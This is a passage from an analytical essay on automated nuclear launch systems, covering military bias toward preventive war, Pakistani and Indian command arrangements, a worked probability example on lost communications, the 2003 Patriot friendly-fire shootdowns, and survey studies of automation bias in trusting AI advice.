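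An optimist can fairly argue that a system may be safe even if nobody can prove it in advance. Littlewood notes that the service records of recent airliners have confirmed what their engineers claimed before the aircraft flew, although equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight in 1996. Accident records eventually reveal mistaken judgements about airliners, but the first clear evidence that engineers were wrong about a dead hand might be a nuclear launch.

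## Military biases, and whether machines restrain them or build them in

Tests can't show how a launch system should treat an ambiguous signal in a nuclear crisis, so somebody has to decide that in advance. In many countries that person would be a military officer, or an engineer working to an officer's specification. Sagan thinks officers see war differently from civilians, and if he is right, their outlook could shape the system's settings.

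### Why Sagan expects officers to favour striking first

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects a worse one later. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan gives five reasons why preventive war appeals more to officers than to civilians. Officers are more likely to think that war will come eventually, because of who joins the military and how it trains them. They learn to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces, which leaves out the diplomatic and moral harm. They prefer offensive plans, because an attacker can follow a rehearsed plan while the enemy has to improvise. They plan one step at a time, and they consider the postwar world the politicians' responsibility.

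His best evidence comes from the early Cold War. In September 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top American officers, wrote that the United States could not let an aggressor strike the first blow. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950 and fired the head of the Air War College for recommending it to the press. Support for it continued in private, and in August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned the Joint Chiefs that the country was on a "suicidal path" if it let the Soviet Union build enough weapons to destroy it. President Eisenhower objected mainly on practical grounds, asking a group of officers in 1954 what they would do with a starving, ungoverned wasteland from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

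Sagan finds the same split elsewhere. In the early 1960s, the Joint Chiefs thought a strike on China's nuclear sites was feasible and wanted the government to consider using nuclear weapons for it, but senior State Department officials were opposed. In 1969, the Soviet military prepared for a similar strike, but the Politburo did not approve it.

Waltz replies that soldiers are no more likely than civilians to recommend force in a crisis. He thinks anyone, "political leader or man in the street", can see what nuclear war would mean. In his 1981 paper he suggested that soldiers may even be more cautious, because generals dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. Some of Sagan's evidence supports Waltz. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, Truman's senior military and civilian advisers all recommended against using the atomic bomb there. Some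 civilians also called for preventive war in the Truman years, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

Sagan accepts that Waltz may be right about military interventions in general, but not about preventive war. Both could be right, since Sagan's evidence comes mostly from peacetime plans and memoranda and Waltz's claim is about advice in a crisis. But engineers would write an automated system's rules in peacetime, so if officers become more cautious when war is close, their caution may come too late to change the software.

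### Pakistan and India

The army has governed Pakistan directly for several long periods since independence in 1947. In the autumn of 1962, senior officers urged President Ayub Khan to attack India while it was fighting China, and he refused. In 1965 his government went to war, hoping to take Kashmir before India finished an expected military build-up. Sagan worries that similar reasoning could prevail in a future crisis. But both episodes predate Pakistan's nuclear weapons by decades, and Ayub was himself a general, so the cautious decision in 1962 and the reckless one in 1965 were both made under a military ruler.

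Civilians formally have a large role in Pakistan's nuclear decisions, since the prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. But a military-led secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, manages the arsenal from day to day. A constitutional amendment of November 2025 strengthened the army's position by creating a commander for the strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation.

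In India, a political council under the prime minister has to authorise nuclear use, and for decades politicians and scientists gave the armed forces little part in nuclear policy. But Sagan notes that India's political leaders did not thoroughly supervise the nuclear weapons complex. The accidental BrahMos launch shows that a country can keep tight political control of nuclear decisions and still have careless missile crews.

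If India and Pakistan both automated their warning systems, Pakistani officers would probably write the specification for theirs and run it. In India, scientists and civilian officials would have more say. They might want their own technology used, but someone outside the armed forces could object to a risky setting. A looser trigger in Pakistan would not prove Sagan right about military culture, because fear of India's stronger conventional forces could also explain it.

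### Where a bias could enter

An automated launch system needs at least four decisions that no sensor can make for its designers.

| Decision | What Sagan's officers would tend to choose | A more cautious choice |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the system | Signs that an attack is coming | Nuclear explosions on home soil |
| How to class an ambiguous signal | Hostile until someone shows otherwise | Unknown until a different kind of sensor confirms it |
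| What happens when communications fail | The system treats silence as an attack | The system treats silence as a fault and waits |
| Who may switch it off | Only the command that runs it | The political leader, or any of several people at separate sites |

Officers could make every choice in the middle column in good faith. Someone who thinks war is coming anyway will worry more about missing the attack than about a false alarm. An officer whose job is to detect attacks will think less about the political consequences of being wrong. Restricting the off switch is also defensible, since a traitor or an enemy agent could use it. In the finished program, these choices may look like ordinary technical settings, and a prime minister who would reject a general's proposal for preventive war might never hear about a threshold in a computer file.

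Designers can also inherit a bias by copying an older system. American intelligence recognised North Korea's secret nuclear waste sites in the early 1990s because the builders had closely followed Soviet designs. A country that copied Perimeter might also copy Soviet assumptions about how long to wait and how many missiles would survive, even though its territory and arsenal were far smaller.

### Counting a lost radio link as an attack

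Suppose a missile base loses its radio link with the capital during a crisis. The numbers here are invented. On any day, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an enemy destroys the capital, and if that happens, the link fails 90 percent of the time. Storms, power cuts and faulty equipment break the link on 2 percent of days without an attack.

Out of 100,000 such days, attacks would break the link on 90 and ordinary faults on about 2,000. When the link breaks, the chance that an attack caused it is therefore 90 in about 2,090, or 4.3 percent. If the system launched every time it lost contact, about 96 percent of its launches would be mistakes.

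A designer might try to prevent this by programming the system to launch only when the chance of an attack is above 50 percent. But the program needs an estimate of how likely an attack was before the link failed. If the planners believe that war is close and enter 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000, the program calculates a 70 percent chance of an attack from the same silence and launches, even though the radio, sensors and formula are unchanged.

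A backup link may not help. If both links go silent and the program treats the failures as independent, it will calculate a 67 percent chance of an attack, even starting from the original figure of 1 in 1,000. If both links depend on the same power supply and always fail together, the second silence adds no information and the true figure is still 4.3 percent.

Silence is also weaker evidence of an attack in a crisis than in peacetime. If enemy jamming breaks the link on 20 percent of the days without an attack, the chance that silence means an attack falls to about 0.5 percent. A program that still used the peacetime failure rate would overestimate the chance of an attack when mistakes were most likely.

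The default response to silence matters as much as the estimate. A base that has heard nothing for two hours could launch, or it could send someone to find out what has happened. Launching works better after a real decapitation strike, but the fault that starts the countdown may also block the message that would stop it. Saddam Hussein's instructions to his missile officers in 1990–91 resembled the launch rule, since the officers could take the loss of all links with Baghdad as evidence of a nuclear attack.

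### When a machine restrains officers

Automation can also take discretion away from the officers Sagan worries about. In 1962, crews at Malmstrom rigged their missiles to give themselves the power to launch, which they could not have done if the missiles had needed an electronic code from the president. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a ruler who fears a coup might automate to keep that power from officers.

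Sagan's history strengthens this argument. Truman and Eisenhower had to overrule generals who wanted to consider preventive war, and a lock physically enforces a leader's refusal. Sagan also describes how Iran's army and Revolutionary Guards developed offensive plans for chemical weapons, although the government's policy appeared defensive. If such forces acquired nuclear weapons, a lock would stop them from acting on their own doctrine without the government's agreement.

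The argument is weaker for a dead hand. A machine would follow the leader's rule exactly, whereas an officer with predelegated authority might launch early out of fear or anger. That helps only if the rule is good. In the example of the lost radio link, an officer who broke the rule might save the country.

Automation should therefore reduce unauthorised use when it can only block a launch and the leader who holds the code is more cautious than the officers. It is more likely to build in the officers' biases when it can start a launch and the military sets the thresholds in secret. Formal political control may make little difference unless the leader has advisers who understand the settings. If the leader misjudges the enemy, locking out the officers could remove people who might have refused a reckless order.

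Civilian oversight also takes expertise. In the 1950s, the Strategic Air Command's crisis plans sent its bombers to overseas bases that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy. RAND analysts noticed the problem, but the command resisted, and its plans changed only after the analysts briefed senior air force leaders directly. A small state with a secret nuclear programme may have no independent analysts to find such flaws and press for changes.

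By this reasoning, a code lock controlled by India's political leaders would probably restrain officers, while a dead hand designed by Pakistan's army would be more likely to build in the army's assumptions. A North Korean system might prevent a mutiny but still launch because of Kim's own fears.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Even a well-designed warning system depends on whether its operators question it. Patriot, an American air defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

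Patriot's automatic mode came from an older system, Safeguard, which the United States designed to stop Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that so much automation made sense for the opening of a nuclear war, when almost any risk seemed acceptable. It suited Patriot much less well because Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and his early studies advised against using automatic mode for ordinary air defence. The army changed its mind after using that mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

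In the first accident, the system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. A British inquiry thought the crew might have recognised the aircraft if they had known more about what was happening around them. In this case, poor communications made the crew more dependent on the system.

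After the first shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. Their solution helped cause the second accident.

1. Units put their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode.
2. Electromagnetic interference makes the system report a ballistic missile that doesn't exist.
3. The officer directing the units orders, "Bring your launchers to ready." He means only to prepare.
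4. The first available launcher becomes ready, and the system fires it automatically.
5. The interceptor looks for the missile with its own seeker and finds the F-18.

A small nuclear state could make the same mistake by leaving its launch software running and relying on unready missiles as the safeguard. If the software had already registered a false attack, an order to prepare the missiles would amount to an order to fire them.

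American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, and the two against friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of them. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that this rate led a commanding general to request a study of the crews' performance. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes the results. The researchers found automation bias among the crews but put much of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The army's own board of inquiry criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and said that training emphasised rote drills over critical thinking.

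Hawley goes further and says that before the war the army expected crews to trust the system without question. This is his description, not the wording of an army order, and he had been warning about Patriot since 1992, so he had a position to defend. But the board's findings are consistent with his account. He also says that after 1991 the army reduced its crews' training and experience. The army later added a setting that requires operators to consent explicitly before the system fires, and taught them to check its classifications.

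Militaries want automation because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step, and Patriot's other nine engagements did hit ballistic missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automatic fire would have made more sense if the coalition had faced heavy missile attacks. Instead, the coalition quickly gained control of the air, and much of what Patriot's radars detected was friendly. The automatic setting suited the war that planners expected, and crews were poorly placed to notice that conditions were different.

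### Experience and trust in AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on it. *International Studies Quarterly* published the study in 2024. They surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city-dwellers.

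Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

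Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the least background had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most, even though people with more background tended to trust AI more in general. They think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while greater knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

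The main measure is a rough guide to automation bias, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Participants got only 53 percent of the practice rounds correct, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The top of the scale also rests on few people, because only 25 participants correctly answered both questions that tested their knowledge of AI.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested people more like launch officers. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the AI in switching to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the public. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting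 for differences such as age and AI background, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

Training might explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right against 52 percent for the comparison group. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did and well after the release of ChatGPT.

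Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent otherwise). Trusting it more is reasonable if the description is accurate. But a government that can't test its launch system realistically may still tell its officers that it is thoroughly tested, and disciplined officers might be especially inclined to believe this.

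Neither study tested whether people miss an attack because the machine raises no alarm, and neither included anyone from India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, or anyone who controls nuclear weapons. A launch officer may face one real alarm in a career, among colleagues and under orders, and knows that a mistake could kill millions. Those stakes may make officers more sceptical of a machine, as Petrov was in 1983, though Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that people check a system less when it has been consistently accurate. The percentages therefore can't predict how often launch officers would accept a false warning. The more useful finding is that reliance on a machine varies with people's background and with what they hear about it, so a military can probably reduce or increase automation bias.

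The US Army had a clear motive to teach Patriot crews to doubt their system after Patriots killed friendly pilots. A government with a dead hand would have mixed motives, because its deterrent depends on officers who launch on the system's signal. If it trained them to question every alarm, its enemies might hope the officers would question a real one.
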